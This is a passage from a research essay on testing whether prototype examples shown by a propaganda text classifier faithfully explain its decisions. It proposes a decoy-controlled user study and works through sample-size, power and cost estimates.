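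For a person who wants to know whether a sentence is propaganda, accuracy is what matters, and a controlled comparison is enough to measure it. But the prototypes must then be compared with everything else that might raise accuracy, including the prediction alone, a textbook's examples, or a short training course, and their connection to the model is no longer an advantage.

The reply fails when the decision is about the model. Summary 3 in the bail study was very useful for predicting outputs, since it agreed with the model 98.2% of the time. But it was harmful for deciding whether to deploy the model, because it raised approval from 9.1% to 88%. Similarly, a user trying to repair a classifier will waste effort replacing a prototype that seems to be causing errors if the errors come from elsewhere.

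*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* proposes simulatability as a common measure for different kinds of explanation, but notes that explanations that improve prediction may still differ in faithfulness, helpfulness or the trust they produce. A claim that an explanation is useful should therefore name the task. An explanation has to be faithful to be useful for auditing and repair, and a study of some other task cannot show that it is faithful.

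### A study with decoys

A study can be designed so that merely plausible examples and those the model relied on lead to different results. Its main comparison would be with a decoy control group, which sees believable examples the model did not rely on.

Participants would see a sentence, the classifier's label for it and five examples, and then predict the label of an edited version of the sentence. As in Hase and Bansal's test, half of the edits would change the label. The original sentences would include equal numbers from the four combinations of label and correctness, and the classifier would use projection, so that every displayed example was a real prototype. Three groups would differ only in the examples:

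- The prototype group sees the examples for the five prototypes that contributed most to the label.
- The random group sees five random training sentences with the same mix of labels as the prototype group's examples, and no other resemblance to them.
- The decoy group sees five training sentences that also have the same mix of labels, and that look like good matches, but that played no part in the decision.

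Making good decoys is the difficult part. The procedure could be:

1. Use a separate, general-purpose sentence encoder to find training sentences that resemble the test sentence and have the required labels.
2. Discard any that the classifier itself places close to the test sentence or to one of its five top prototypes.
3. Put each remaining decoy's vector in the place of the prototype it would replace on the display, and run the classifier again. If the scores hardly change, the decoy describes the model as well as the prototype does, so discard it.
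4. Ask a separate set of readers how well each example matches its sentence, and keep the decoys that score about as high as the prototypes.

If few candidates survive the third step, that is also a finding about the classifier. In the construction with one prototype at 1 and another at 0, no decoy would survive because every propaganda sentence is interchangeable with every other, so there are no specific examples that explain the classifier.

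In a final task, participants would see prototypes and decoys for a few new sentences side by side and say which set the model had used. This adapts Levy and colleagues' method of placing one sentence that had a real influence among others that had none. The task has to come last because people who know about decoys will read the examples differently. Afterwards, the researchers would also have to tell the random and decoy groups that their examples had not come from the model's reasoning.

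Researchers can also measure how much each prototype matters by removing or strengthening it and running the model again, which requires no participants. *Prototype Language Models* proposes this for its own architecture.

### How many people and how many sentences

The only published comparison of a text prototype classifier's displayed examples with random ones in a propaganda prediction test is the one for ProtoTEx, where the shares of correct answers were 50% and 43.3%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size at the usual 5% threshold, the number of independent responses each group needs is

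n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.433 × 0.567 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ 0.067² ≈ 865

The ProtoTEx percentages fit a test with only 60 responses per group. Three groups of 865 make about 2,600 responses, assuming every response comes from a different person.

If each person answers several questions, the standard correction multiplies n by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of answers per person and ρ is the correlation between two answers from the same person. The table assumes 20 answers per person.

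| Correlation between one person's answers | Responses per group | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 865 | 44 |
| 0.02 | 1,194 | 60 |
| 0.05 | 1,687 | 85 |
| 0.10 | 2,509 | 126 |

Sentences need the same treatment as people because they are also only a sample. If every group sees the same sentences, differences in difficulty cancel out, but prototypes will still help more on some sentences than on others.

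Suppose the benefit varies from sentence to sentence with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, an invented but modest figure. With 20 sentences, the number in the ProtoTEx study, the average benefit would have a standard error of 4.5 points from the choice of sentences alone. A true benefit of 6.7 points would then reach significance only about a third of the time, even with an unlimited number of participants. No number of people gives an 80% chance with fewer than 70 sentences. Above that, sentences and people can replace each other to some extent. With 20 answers each and a correlation of 0.05, the study would need roughly:

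| Sentences in the study | People per group |
|---|---|
| 70 or fewer | No number is enough |
| 100 | 280 |
| 200 | 130 |
| 300 | 110 |

A reasonable plan would be to use about 200 sentences and 390 people in three groups, with each person seeing 20 sentences. Levy and colleagues' participants took 52 seconds per question on average and earned about £11 an hour. At those rates, answering the prediction questions would take about 114 hours in total and cost about £1,250, before instructions, bonuses and fees. The analysis should use a mixed-effects logistic regression, which estimates the difference between groups while allowing for variation in people's skill, the difficulty of the sentences, and how much the examples help with each sentence.

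This plan can detect a gap of 6.7 points between prototypes and random examples. The gap between prototypes and decoys will probably be smaller, because decoys are better examples than random ones. Detecting a gap half as large would take four times as many responses and at least 280 sentences. Testing both gaps, each at a stricter significance threshold of 2.5%, would add about a fifth more responses. Researchers would need fewer participants if they showed each one all three kinds of example, but participants who have just seen several poor sets may stop reading the good ones.

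### What each result would support

| Accuracy at predicting the edited sentence | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Prototypes beat decoys and random examples | The model's own examples tell people something about this model that lookalikes do not |
| Prototypes and decoys do equally well, and both beat random examples | People learn from any good example; the gain is no evidence about how the model decided |
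| All three do equally well | The examples do not help with prediction, or people ignore them; faithfulness remains open |
| Decoys beat prototypes | Examples that look right help people more than the ones the model used |

Prototypes beat random examples in both of the first two rows, so the rows would look the same without a decoy group. Even a large study therefore cannot show whether an explanation is faithful if its only control is random examples.

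"Equally well" has to mean more than "not significantly different". The researchers should decide in advance what difference would be too small to matter, perhaps 3 points, and claim equality only if the whole confidence interval lies within that margin. With the 200 sentences and 390 people above, the interval would extend nearly 5 points on either side of the estimate, so the study could not support the second row at that margin, whatever the averages were.

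The side-by-side question helps to interpret the other results. If people predict better with prototypes but cannot tell them from decoys, they are using information they cannot identify, and asking them which explanation seems right would not have revealed this. If they choose decoys more often than prototypes, they are judging by plausibility and find the model's real examples less convincing.

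The first row is the best result a prototype classifier could achieve, and it would still leave the encoder unexplained. Edits can test whether people have learned the right property of the examples only if they change one property without changing another. For the sentence about the politician, one edit could apply "feeding frenzy" to fans of a football club, which keeps the loaded phrase and changes the subject. Another could keep the scandal and describe the interest in it neutrally. If the model's label follows the subject but participants expect it to follow the loaded phrase, the displayed examples have misled them, even though all of them are real prototypes.
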